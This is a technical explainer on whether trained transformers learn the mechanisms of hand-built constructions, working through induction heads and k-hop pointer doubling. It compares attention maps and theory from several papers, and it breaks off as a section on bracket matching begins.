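# Testing whether trained transformers learn the mechanisms predicted by hand-built ones

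## How a hand-built transformer becomes a testable prediction

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and computes a prediction at each position, usually of the next symbol. Large language models are transformers. A transformer's behaviour depends on numerical weights, which an optimiser normally finds by adjusting them over many examples. For a small enough task, a researcher can instead choose all the weights by hand and explain what each one does. A transformer built this way is a *construction*, while a *trained model* is one whose weights an optimiser found.

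Theorists construct transformers by hand mainly to prove what transformers can compute. But a construction also suggests that a transformer trained on the same task may learn the same *mechanism*, meaning that it computes the same sequence of intermediate quantities on the way to the answer. Experiments can test whether it does.

### The parts of a transformer

*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects recipes for writing algorithms into a transformer's weights, starting from the standard definitions. The input is a sequence of *tokens*, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. In a language model these are words or pieces of words, but in the example below they are single letters. The network turns the token at position $i$ into a vector $x_i$, a list of numbers, by adding a vector for the token's identity to a vector for its position.

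An *attention head* lets each position take a weighted average of information from other positions. It multiplies $x_i$ by three matrices. The first product is a *query*, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, which encodes what position $i$ should look for. The second is a *key*, $k_i = W_K x_i$, against which the head compares queries. The third is a *value vector*, $v_i = W_V x_i$, the information that position $i$ offers to any position that attends to it. The head then computes

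$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad c_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score of position $j$ when computing the output at position $i$, and $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The middle formula, the *softmax*, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output $c_i$ is the weighted average of the value vectors. The sums stop at $i$ because a network that predicts the next token must not use later tokens. The *causal mask* enforces this by setting every later score to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero.

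The *attention map* is the table of weights $a_{ij}$, with one row for each position that reads and one column for each position it may read from. It does not include the value vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that where a head reads from and what it moves depend on separate matrices, so two heads can have the same map and move different information.

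A *layer* consists of one or more heads followed by a *feed-forward* part, which multiplies the vector at each position separately by a matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The heads and the feed-forward part each add their output to the vector they received, which is called a *residual connection*. The vector at each position is therefore a running sum, and later layers can use what earlier layers added to it. After the last layer, a matrix converts each vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

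### An induction head, worked by hand

In the induction heads task, a model must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and return the token that followed it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) define the task exactly in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. For the token $\sigma_i$, let $j$ be the largest position before $i$ with $\sigma_j = \sigma_i$. The correct output is $\sigma_{j+1}$, or a special "no match" symbol if no such $j$ exists. For example, on the sequence A B C A, the correct output at the last position is B. Elhage and colleagues found attention heads that do this in small language models and named them *induction heads*.

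The usual construction has two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, B and the second A have no information in common before the first layer. The vector at position 2 doesn't yet record that B came after an A, so the first layer has to add that information.

Suppose each vector has separate compartments for the token, its position and the previous token, and the code for each token or position is a list of zeros with a single 1. In the first layer, the query at position $i$ is the code for position $i-1$, and each key is the code for its own position. The score is 1 for the position just before and 0 for all others. The value vector is the token, which the head writes into the previous-token compartment. If the weights are large enough for the softmax to put nearly all the attention on the highest-scoring position, the first attention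 map is as follows (a dash marks positions that the mask hides).

| Reading position | 1: A | 2: B | 3: C | 4: A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A | 1 | – | – | – |
| 2: B | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 3: C | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 4: A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Position 1 can attend only to itself, so the head would record that the first A follows an A, and the second layer would later wrongly treat position 1 as a match. Yang and colleagues avoid this by storing a zero vector in that position's predecessor compartment. The four predecessor compartments then hold the zero vector, A, B and C, in that order.

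In the second layer, the query is the position's own token, the key is the predecessor compartment, and the value is again the token. At position 4 the query is A, and only position 2 has A as its predecessor, so the scores are 0, 1, 0, 0. A softmax over these scores gives position 2 a weight of only 0.48. Multiplying the query matrix by ten raises the weight to 0.9999.

| Reading position | 1: A | 2: B | 3: C | 4: A |
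|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A | 1 | – | – | – |
| 2: B | ½ | ½ | – | – |
| 3: C | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | – |
| 4: A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output is B, the value at position 2. Longer inputs need only slightly larger weights. Yang and colleagues show that, in general, if the best of $n$ scores leads the rest by $\gamma$, the softmax weights differ from all-or-nothing weights by at most $2ne^{-\gamma}$ in total. To keep this difference small, the lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the length.

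In the middle rows of the second map, attention spreads evenly because B and C have not occurred before and so match no key. The version in *The Transformer Cookbook* adds a small bonus for later positions, so a token attends to its most recent match, or to itself if there is none. When there was no match, the trained heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attended to a special start token and copied almost nothing from it. All three designs return B after A B C A, but their second-layer maps differ.

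### From construction to experiment

To turn a hand-built transformer into a testable prediction, researchers choose a task, build a construction for it, prove what the construction can do, then train models on the task and compare them with the construction. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) took nearly all of these steps for induction heads in *Birth of a Transformer*.

Their task is *synthetic*, meaning that an exact rule generates the examples, so a computer can produce as many as training needs. Each sequence has 256 characters and mostly follows the letter-pair statistics of a Shakespeare text. The exceptions are the characters that come after a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, the same character always follows a given trigger, but that character changes from sequence to sequence. Statistics memorised in training don't reveal it, so a network that predicts it reliably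 must be using the earlier part of the sequence.

That kind of control is the main reason for using synthetic tasks. The experimenter knows the right answer and can also write an *out-of-distribution test*, which uses kinds of input that were absent from training. Differences between architectures also tend to be large. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2025), two architectures can score 90% and 5% on synthetic tasks, while experiments on real text often show a noisy gap of around 2%.

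This approach makes the tests less realistic. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025), which uses random strings without grammar or meaning, says that extending its findings to natural language would be inappropriate. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) directly supports this caution. It gave the same tasks to small transformers, trained from scratch on each task, and to five pretrained language models answering without intermediate reasoning. The small transformers learned the single-lookup induction task, but none of the language models solved it at the longest inputs. The reverse was true for the task of deciding whether a graph contains a given edge.

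For the second step, Bietti and colleagues wrote their construction as three matrices that each store a list of associations. Each matrix is a sum of products $v u^\top$, and multiplying it by one of the $u$ vectors returns the matching $v$, provided the $u$ vectors are nearly perpendicular, as random high-dimensional vectors are. The first matrix pairs each position with the one before it. The second pairs a trigger with the copy of itself that the first layer leaves on the following token. The third pairs the token that the head retrieves with a high output score for that token.

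The third step yields an *expressivity result*, a proof that some setting of the weights solves a task or that none does. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no feed-forward parts are enough for the basic induction head. Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer needs $hmp$ to grow at least in proportion to the input length $n$, where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the length of the vectors and $p$ the bits of precision. Two layers are enough with $h$ and $m$ fixed and $p$ growing as $\log n$.

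The proof reduces a communication problem to the induction task. Alice has $k$ bits, and Bob has an index and must name the bit at that index after one message from Alice. Alice must send at least $k$ bits for Bob to always be right. To turn this problem into an input for the network, the proof lists Alice's bits in order, puts a marker before each one, and ends the sequence with a question mark. Bob sets the markers, placing a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before every other bit. A network that solves the induction task will then output the bit Bob needs. In a single layer, the last position averages over the raw tokens, and that average splits into a part that depends on Alice's tokens and a part that depends on Bob's. Alice therefore needs to send only her partial average and total weight for each head, which takes on the order of $hmp$ bits. So $hmp$ must be at least proportional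 to $k$, and hence to $n$. The argument fails for two layers because the second layer receives vectors in which each of Alice's bits is already combined with the marker before it, so the two parts no longer separate.

After training, the two-layer models of Bietti and colleagues predicted the characters after repeated triggers with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. One-layer models reached about 55%. This fits the theorem, but the theorem does not explain it, because for sequences of length 256 a single head with vectors of length 128, the usual size in these experiments, already meets the theorem's bound. The one-layer models' failure may have more to do with training or with how a single head combines tokens. The attention maps of the two-layer models resembled the construction. The first head attended to the previous token, and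 the second mainly to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. With fixed triggers, however, the second head did this only for those triggers, so it had learned a narrower rule than the general induction task requires.

### What an existence proof leaves open

A construction shows that at least one setting of the weights solves the task, but other settings may solve it in other ways. Yang and colleagues list four ways to make a head look up a chosen position, using different position codes and matrices. These differ only in their weights, since all four produce the same attention map under all-or-nothing attention. The mechanism can also differ, as with induction heads, where Elhage and colleagues note a second algorithm that is available when later layers can read the position codes.

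Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a task that a model can also learn to solve with a much worse mechanism. In their training sequences, a trigger appears twice, and the answer is the token right after its first appearance. There are as many irrelevant tokens before the first trigger as between the answer and the second trigger. With three in each gap, the answer is at position 5 and the second trigger is at position 9. An induction head finds the answer by matching the two triggers, while a *positional shortcut* always reads the midpoint, whatever the tokens are. Both can reach 100% accuracy in training. If the gaps become one and five, the answer moves to position 3, but the shortcut still returns the token at position 5.

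Which one does training produce? Kawata and colleagues proved that in a simplified one-layer model the answer depends on how varied the gaps are. Every gap length needs its own positional association, so variety spreads the shortcut thin, while the token-matching association is the same for all lengths and accumulates. If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with gap $\ell$, the relative strength of the shortcut is

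$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

The model learns the induction head rather than the shortcut when $R$ falls below a threshold, which shrinks proportionally as the number of possible triggers grows. Their proof covers a single large training step on each matrix, with the previous token already supplied in the input, which is far from ordinary practice. They also trained a three-layer transformer with a standard optimiser. More varied gaps again led to higher accuracy on unequal gaps and fewer shortcut errors, though the change was less sharp.

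Even with the data fixed, chance can determine which mechanism a transformer learns. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a three-layer network with three possible induction circuits. Across training runs from several thousand random starting points, or *seeds*, the circuit the network learned depended on its initial weights.

Training may also fail to find any solution. Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven formal theories with experiments on 19 tasks, and predictions that a task is hard matched the results much better than predictions that it is easy. They attribute this to "easy" predictions tending to rest on handcrafted constructions, which training need not find. For example, five of the six theories that apply to induction predict that it is easy, whether the network must do one lookup or chain two or three.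 In their experiments, four-layer transformers learned the single lookup but failed at both chains, with up to 65,536 training examples and five seeds. On parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones), the models did not even fit their training data. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that parity is unlearnable from random starting weights once inputs are long enough.

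There is much less theory about what training finds than about what weights can express. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) turns a class of constructions into a bound on the number of examples needed to learn them. For a network with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and weights that take $Q$ possible values, on the order of $L d \log Q / \varepsilon$ examples are enough to bring the error below $\varepsilon$. But the bound assumes a learner that draws random weights until some setting fits all the examples, which is not how anyone trains a real network. Bietti and colleagues came closer to practice by showing that, in a simplified setting, three gradient steps recover their induction head, with one step on each matrix, starting from the output end.

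### Kinds of agreement

"The trained model works like the construction" can therefore mean several things. They run here roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

1. *Same accuracy.* The trained model solves the task about as well as the construction. The midpoint shortcut passes this test in training, so accuracy on familiar inputs says little about mechanism.

2. *Same failures.* A mechanism predicts where a network will go wrong and what it will answer when it does. Kawata and colleagues counted how often their models returned the token at the midpoint of unequal-gap sequences, a mistake specific to the shortcut. Success on strange inputs is informative in the same way. Elhage and colleagues fed their models random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places.

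3. *Same attention maps.* In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a two-layer model showed no sign of either kind of head at training step 120. By step 200 its error had dropped, the first layer attended to the previous token and the second to the successor of the match. This narrows the possibilities, since the midpoint shortcut would produce a different map. It still leaves out what the heads carry.

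4. *Same intermediate quantities.* The construction predicts that after the first layer the vector at each position contains the identity of the previous token. One can look for that partial result in the trained model's vectors, whatever the attention map looks like.

5. *Same weights, up to harmless changes.* A direct comparison of numbers is useless, because one can rotate all the internal vectors, adjust the matrices to compensate and leave every output unchanged. Bietti and colleagues got round this by freezing the token and position vectors at known random values. They could then count how many of the construction's associations each trained matrix ranked first. Training recovered the associations, but unevenly: the previous-token matrix learned the first 64 positions much faster than later ones, probably because the first appearance of a trigger is usually early and finding it is enough.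 When a feed-forward layer trained alongside, it came to compete with the output matrix, and the match with the construction slipped a little.

6. *Same response to interventions.* An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a network's internal values, made to see what the output depends on. In the construction, the first layer matters only through what it passes to the second. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested this by removing the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output while holding the second layer's attention and value vectors as they were. Accuracy went from 99.99% to 99.98%. Earlier in training the first-layer heads had still been helping directly, so the model came to match the construction only later on.

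The order of the last two is debatable. Identical weights would guarantee identical responses to every intervention. But real comparisons of weights only ever find a partial resemblance, and an intervention can show whether the output depends on the part that resembles the construction. Scale also matters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that removing heads confirms the induction account in small attention-only models, and that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with feed-forward layers.

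Interventions do not guarantee a unique answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several different algorithms that each matched the same network perfectly under a standard causal test. Passing such a test is stronger evidence for a construction than having the right attention map, but a rival construction might pass too, and the only way to find out is to build it and run the same test.

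## Following a chain of lookups: trained attention that resembles the construction

An induction head makes a single lookup. Repeating the lookup on each token returned gives a chain. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) turned following such chains into a task. They found a construction that follows a chain in far fewer layers than the chain has links. They also trained transformers on the task and compared them with the construction, mainly through attention maps.

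### The k-hop task

For a position $i$, let $\mathrm{find}(i)$ be the position just after the most recent earlier copy of the token at $i$. Moving from $i$ to $\mathrm{find}(i)$ is one *hop*. In the *k-hop induction task*, the correct output at $i$ is the token reached after $k$ hops, or a null symbol if the chain ends early because a token has no earlier copy. The model must give an output at every position, using only the tokens up to that position. The plain induction task is the case $k = 1$.

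In the sequence D E C D B C A B A, suppose we start from the last A, at position 9. The previous A is at position 7, so the first hop leads to position 8, a B. The previous B is at position 5, so the second hop leads to position 6, a C. The third hop leads to position 4, a D, and the fourth to position 2, an E, which is the correct four-hop output. The table gives the position each token reaches after one, two and four hops, with a dash where the chain is broken.

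| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | D | E | C | D | B | C | A | B | A |
| One hop | – | – | – | 2 | – | 4 | – | 6 | 8 |
| Two hops | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | – | 4 | 6 |
| Four hops | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 |

### Pointer doubling

The construction of Sanford and colleagues follows a chain of 16 hops in six layers, because each layer from the third onwards doubles the number of hops already resolved. The obvious method of following one hop per layer would need 17 layers, since it takes one layer to record each token's predecessor and then $k$ more to follow $k$ hops.

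The first two layers work like an ordinary induction head, except that the second also copies the location of the token it finds. After layer 2, each position holds a *pointer*, the number in the "one hop" row of the table. In layer 3, each position attends to the place its pointer gives and copies the pointer stored there. Position 9 has a pointer to 8, and position 8 has a pointer to 6, so position 9 ends up with a pointer to 6, two hops back. In layer 4, position 9 attends to position 6 and copies its two-hop pointer to position 2, which is the end of position 9's four-hop chain. The method is fast because all positions are updated in parallel, so the second half of position 9's chain has already been computed at position 6.

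After layer $\ell$, each position thus holds a pointer that reaches $2^{\ell-2}$ hops back. This proves that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers suffice for $k$ hops, with one head per layer and vectors whose length does not grow with the input. The proof assumes that numbers have a precision of order $\log n$ bits for an input of length $n$, and that the network can apply any function to the vector at a single position, which real feed-forward parts can only approximate.

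The theorem's layer count is right when $k$ is a power of two, but for other values of $k$ the construction in the published proof needs one more layer. For those values, each position carries a second pointer, meant to add up the powers of two that make $k$. The formula allows three layers for $k = 3$, yet after three layers no position holds a pointer more than two hops back. The extra layer doesn't affect the logarithmic growth, but it matters for the experiments because it changes which chains a network of a given depth should be able to follow by doubling. With three, four, five and six layers, the formula gives limits of 3, 7, 15 and 31 hops, whereas the mechanism in the proof reaches 2, 4, 8 and 16.

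Networks that cannot process all positions at once do much worse. Sanford and colleagues prove that a recurrent network, which reads tokens one by one and carries a memory of fixed size, needs either at least $k$ layers or a memory that grows at least in proportion to $n/k^6$. A one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate steps similarly needs either at least $k$ steps or a very large layer.

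### What the lower bound assumes

Sanford and colleagues show that, if a conjecture about parallel computing holds, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$. The conjecture concerns systems of many machines that exchange messages in rounds, where each machine's memory is much smaller than the input. It states that such a system needs on the order of $\log n$ rounds to tell whether a graph is one cycle of $n$ nodes or two separate cycles of $n/2$. Computer scientists widely believe this, but nobody has proved it.

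A system of this kind can simulate an $L$-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to $L$. A graph with $k$ edges can be written as a token sequence in which every two hops move one node along a cycle. After $k$ hops the chain has moved $k/2$ nodes, so it is back at its starting node if the graph has two cycles and on the opposite side if it has one. A transformer that solved the $k$-hop task in far fewer than $\log k$ layers would therefore refute the conjecture.

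The result also requires the number of heads times the vector length to grow more slowly than $k$, and $k$ to grow as some fixed power of $n$, at most its square root. The second condition comes from the encoding, which uses nine tokens per edge and repeats the whole list of edges $k/2$ times. For $k = 16$, that takes 1,153 tokens. The trained models read only 100 tokens, and their four heads times their vector length of 128 is 512, far more than 16, so the lower bound does not explain any failure of these models when they are too shallow.

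### A lookup head made of sines and cosines

To follow a pointer, a head must put nearly all its attention on one position out of $n$, and the theorem allows only vectors of fixed length. The construction does this by placing the positions around a circle. Position $j$ has the key $(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{n}, \sin\frac{2\pi j}{n})$. If the pointer leads to position $t$, the query is the same code for $t$, and the score is

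$$s_j = \beta \cos\frac{2\pi (t-j)}{n},$$

where $\beta$ is a scale that the query and key matrices can set. The score is highest at $j = t$, but only just. For 100 positions and $\beta = 1$, the target scores 1 and its two neighbours score 0.99803, a gap of about 0.002. After the softmax, a head reading from the last position would put only about 2% of its attention on the target.

The target gets 99% of the attention when $\beta$ is about 2,700, because only its two neighbours score close to it and the scores of the other positions fall away quickly. A more cautious calculation treats all 99 other positions as if they scored as high as the neighbours. Their combined weight relative to the target's is then $99\,e^{-0.00197\beta}$, which must fall to $1/99$, so $\beta = \ln(9801)/0.00197$, or roughly 4,700. The gap between the target's score and its neighbours' is close to $2\pi^2/n^2$, so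 a sequence ten times as long needs a scale about a hundred times as large.

By contrast, with perpendicular codes like those in the small induction head worked out earlier, the gap is 1, and a scale of about 9 puts 99% of the attention on the correct position even among 100 positions. But each code must contain as many numbers as the sequence has positions. The circle needs only two numbers per position at any sequence length, but it requires very large weights.

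This problem did not arise in the trained models because their vectors had 128 entries for 100 positions, enough to keep the position codes well apart. Even a model that learned pointer doubling would therefore have little need for this lookup head. A fair comparison should test for the same hops, not the same position codes or weights.

### Error by depth

Sanford and colleagues used random sequences over an alphabet of four letters, with no letter repeated twice in a row, because a repeat would make a hop land where it started. Each input had 100 tokens. The first gave the number of hops, drawn at random from 0 to 16, so a single model had to learn all the chain lengths. The models had the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with two to six layers, four heads per layer, and between 0.4 and 1.2 million parameters. The researchers trained each model from scratch on a laptop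 for 100,000 steps, with 32 new sequences at each step.

The error rate counts only positions where the chain does not break off, since otherwise a model could score well on long chains by always answering "null". Each added layer roughly doubled the longest chain that a model could follow:

- The two-layer model solved the one-hop task but had an error of at least 10% on every longer chain.
- The three-layer model stayed below 1% for one and two hops, and its error rose quickly after that.
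- Four layers worked well up to four hops, five layers up to eight, and six layers up to all 16.

These limits match the hop counts that doubling reaches: 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Sanford and colleagues describe the result as an exact match with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$, but by that formula, three layers should also have handled three hops, so the data fit the doubling mechanism better than they fit the theorem.

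On its own, though, the pattern is weak evidence for pointer doubling. A second set of models had twice as many heads and vectors twice as long, and each performed about as well as a narrower model with one more layer. Doubling cannot explain this, because a layer can at most double the distance, however many heads it has. A position can follow only a pointer it already holds, and the pointer stored at its target is no longer than the one it followed. The wider models must have found some of their answers another way. This is easier because the vectors are longer than the sequence, which leaves room to store much of the input at one position, and because with four letters a hop goes back only about three positions on average, so much of a short chain is nearby.

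### Scoring a head against a predicted lookup

To find out how the models solved the task, Sanford and colleagues compared their attention maps with the lookups that the construction uses. For each number of hops $j$, they built a table $P$ with a 1 where each position should attend if the head follows $j$ hops, and zeros elsewhere. They scored a head's attention map $A$ against it as

$$\langle A, P\rangle = \frac{\lVert A \odot P\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert P\rVert_F},$$

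where $\odot$ multiplies the two tables cell by cell, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose that in every row a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the right position and 0.2 on one other. Per row, the numerator is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \times 1 = 0.825$, so the score is about 0.78. An ordinary cosine similarity, whose numerator is not squared, would be 0.97. The squared version penalizes divided attention much more, and it falls to 0.35 when attention is split evenly between the right position and a wrong one.

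Scores for heads with different numbers of hops are hard to compare because the maximum possible score depends on the number of hops. Where a chain breaks off, the row of $P$ is empty, but the head still has to attend somewhere, and that attention enlarges the score's denominator. Even a perfect head can therefore score no more than the square root of the share of positions that have a target. At about three positions per hop, roughly a quarter of positions have no eight-hop target, so the maximum score for eight hops is about 0.87.

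### How close the maps come

The clearest case is the six-layer model on a 16-hop input. One of its first-layer heads attended to the previous token, as in the construction. Sanford and colleagues show that each of layers 2 to 6 had a head that put nearly all its attention on a single position per row, and that these heads matched 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops, respectively.

They compare this with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and call the correspondence remarkably close, though only the first layer matches. But those numbers are how many hops back each position's pointer reaches after each layer of the construction, while an attention map shows where a head reads. The construction reads by following the pointer from the previous layer. In the example, position 9 attended to position 6, two hops back, to learn what was four hops back. The construction's attention maps therefore point 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops back.

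| Layer | Hops held after the layer (construction) | Hops in the attention map (construction) | Hops in the attention map (trained model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The trained heads match the construction in four of the five layers and are one hop off in the other, which is a closer match than its discoverers described.

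These heads still cannot be the whole mechanism, because one hop is missing. If they were, each position would hold pointers up to four hops back after layer 4. Layer 5 reads three hops back, so it could extend these to seven hops. But the layer 6 head attends eight hops back, which would require an eight-hop pointer. Either other heads supply the missing hop, which is possible because each layer has four heads, or the model gets the information by a route that the construction lacks.

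The maps of the six-layer model come from a single sequence, but scores averaged over ten sequences showed the same heads and the same tendency for deeper layers to match longer hops. The averages for the four-layer model on four-hop chains fit even better, with heads in layers 2 and 3 matching one hop and a head in layer 4 matching two, exactly as in the construction.

One head in the last layer of the trained six-layer model matched one, three, five or seven hops, depending on the number requested in the input. The construction, by contrast, has a fixed $k$ and always reads back a power of two hops. A model trained on all chain lengths at once has to adjust to the number requested, and it seems to do so partly by changing where this head reads.

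A map that points one hop back is also weaker evidence for pointer doubling than it looks. A network could instead follow the chain one hop per layer. In each layer, a position would attend one hop back and copy the pointer it finds there, which reaches one hop further than in the layer before. All its maps would show one hop, however far the pointers reach. Pointer doubling has the same maps in layers 2 and 3, so the two mechanisms look different only from layer 4 onwards. In the four-layer model, the case for doubling therefore depends on layer 4 alone.

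### Where the pattern broke down

The four-layer model was far too shallow for 16 hops, where its error was 61%, compared with about 75% for guessing among four letters. One head in layer 2 still matched one hop, but no head in the deeper layers matched any number of hops well, and attention in those layers was spread out. Sanford and colleagues suggest that the model did better than guessing by making inferences from nearby letters. The comparison shows that the alignment score can be low, and that high scores in deep layers went together with solving the task.

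The models trained on a fixed set of sequences instead of fresh ones are more informative. Those trained on 3,000 sequences performed nearly as well as those with unlimited data, but those trained on 1,000 overfitted and did badly on most chain lengths. On three-hop chains, however, the six-layer model did far better than the four-layer one, although neither had learned to double. Heads in the six-layer model's layers 4, 5 and 6 each matched one hop, which suggests that it followed the chain one step at a time. The four-layer model had one-hop heads in only two layers, and was fairly good at two hops and poor at three.

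So a six-layer transformer can implement either mechanism, and the amount of training data seems to have affected which one it learned. Extra depth helped in both cases, so deeper models performing better is not evidence of doubling either.

### What the comparison leaves untested

Sanford and colleagues draw their conclusions from error rates and attention maps, and they call the evidence from the maps of the six-layer model suggestive, not conclusive. They did not check whether the vector at each position contains the pointer that the construction predicts, or change internal values to see whether the answer changed accordingly. The maps show that a head in layer 6 attends eight hops back, but not that it copies a pointer from there or that the output depends on it. The head could be copying just the letter, or something that later parts of the network ignore.

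Pointer doubling makes predictions that could settle this. In the worked example, position 6 should hold a pointer to position 2 after layer 3. If an experimenter changed it to point to position 3, the four-hop answer at position 9 should change from E to C, while the two-hop answer there should stay the same. In a network that takes one hop per layer, position 9 attends to position 8 in every layer, so the same change would not affect its four-hop answer unless position 8 still had to read that pointer.

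The paper also lists only one trained model for each combination of settings. The random seed can determine which circuit a network learns, so we don't know how often training would produce the same 1, 1, 2, 3, 8 pattern.

### Can gradient descent find the doubling solution?

The four-layer transformers of Altabaa and colleagues failed at chains of two and three lookups, although the construction needs at most four layers for either. The four-layer model here learned chains of up to four lookups. One difference is that they trained each model on a single task, while the models here were trained on short and long chains together.

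Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, show in theory why that could matter. Their task also chains lookups, but half of them depend on facts that are not in the input. Suppose a text says that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To tell on what day John plays, a reader must also know that quarterbacks play football. In the formal version there are $N$ items, $k$ input permutations $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$ that change from example to example, and $k$ hidden permutations $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$ that stay fixed and that the network has to learn. (A permutation sends each item to a different item.) For a starting item $x$, the answer is

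$$(\sigma_k \circ \pi_k \circ \cdots \circ \sigma_1 \circ \pi_1)(x),$$

where the network applies $\pi_1$ first, then $\sigma_1$, and so on.

The construction uses pointer doubling. Its first layer looks up the hidden permutation and combines it with the input permutation to make one hop. Each later layer joins two equal-length chains of hops, so $\log_2 k + 1$ layers are enough when $k$ is a power of two.

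Learning this from full-length chains alone is extremely hard. Wang and colleagues prove it for *statistical query* learners, which can request averages over the data, each correct to within some tolerance, but cannot see individual examples. Gradient descent is roughly this kind of learner, since each step follows an average over examples. Any such learner needs either exponentially many queries in $k$ or averages so precise that estimating them would take exponentially many examples. With unlimited computing time, however, a number of examples roughly proportional to $Nk$ would be enough to identify the hidden permutations. Statistical query learners struggle because a partial solution is almost uncorrelated with the final answer, so the averages don't show whether the learner is making progress.

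Training on easier examples first removes the obstacle. In one scheme, the network sees chains of one hop, then two, then four, and so on up to $k$. Each stage takes one large gradient step on the query and key matrices and one on the output weights. Wang and colleagues prove that on the order of $k^4 N^6$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough. Their proof also shows that in the first stage, the first layer's gradient is dominated by a term that encodes the hidden permutations, as the hand-set matrix does. At each later stage, the next layer learns to attend where the construction attends. The close agreement with the construction is therefore proved for this simplified network, rather than inferred from attention maps.

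The stages don't have to be separate. The layers still learn in order when the network trains on all the chain lengths $1, 2, 4, \dots, k$ at once. While a layer spreads its attention evenly, its output carries no useful signal, so the layers after it receive no gradient and can't start to learn.

Wang and colleagues confirmed both results in networks built to match the theory, with five items and chains of 16 and 8. They also trained a standard transformer, with learned position codes, feed-forward parts and an ordinary optimiser, to follow chains of length four. It learned the task from 100,000 examples that mixed lengths one, two and four, but failed when trained on length four alone. This supports the idea that mixing lengths helped the models in the earlier experiment, which saw every length from 0 to 16.

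The proof omits much of ordinary training. It fixes the value matrices to the construction's pattern, and their gradient would vanish if they started from zero instead. The network needs vectors whose length grows with both $k$ and $N$, and $k$ must be a power of two. The hardness result depends on the hidden permutations, so it does not directly apply to the $k$-hop task, where the input contains everything needed.

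The training data also guide the model towards doubling. The easier examples have 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops, the same distances that pointer doubling reaches at its intermediate steps, and each layer has its own output weights to predict the result for one of these distances. In effect, training supplies the correct answer for every step of the construction. So the theorem shows that gradient descent can learn doubling when the data guide it there, but not that it would do so by default. The models trained on all lengths from 0 to 16 had no particular incentive to use powers of two, and one head in the six-layer model learned to follow three hops instead of four.

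Other theoretical results cover either more tasks or fewer layers. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* studies a class of tasks that includes $k$-hop induction. It proves that if an attention-only network starts with weights made up of simple operations, such as "match this token" or "move back one position", training changes only the strengths of those operations. This reduces millions of weights to a few numbers that a researcher can interpret. There is only experimental evidence, not a proof, that training brings a network with ordinary random weights into this form. For a single hop, *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that gradient descent learns an induction head in a simplified two-layer model.

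Some constructions also go beyond what has been tested or proved about training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast attention mechanisms*, study a cheaper form of attention in which each query reads only from keys close to it, and prove that it too can solve the $k$-hop task with a number of layers proportional to $\log k$. Their experiment on this task covered only one hop. They trained an ordinary softmax model, converted it to the cheaper form, and got the error down to about 10%. In graph search, Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, construct networks in which each added layer roughly doubles how far ahead the search can look, but their proof that training finds the weights covers only the two-layer network, where no doubling occurs.

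## Matching brackets: accurate networks whose attention maps differ

The evidence for pointer doubling came mostly from the attention maps of one trained model per setting. Bracket matching shows why relying on such evidence is risky. Some transformers trained on this task have attention maps that closely resemble a hand-built construction, while others solve it equally well with maps that don't. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that both can happen because the task constrains how attention weights and value vectors combine but leaves the attention weights themselves largely free.

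### Brackets and the stack

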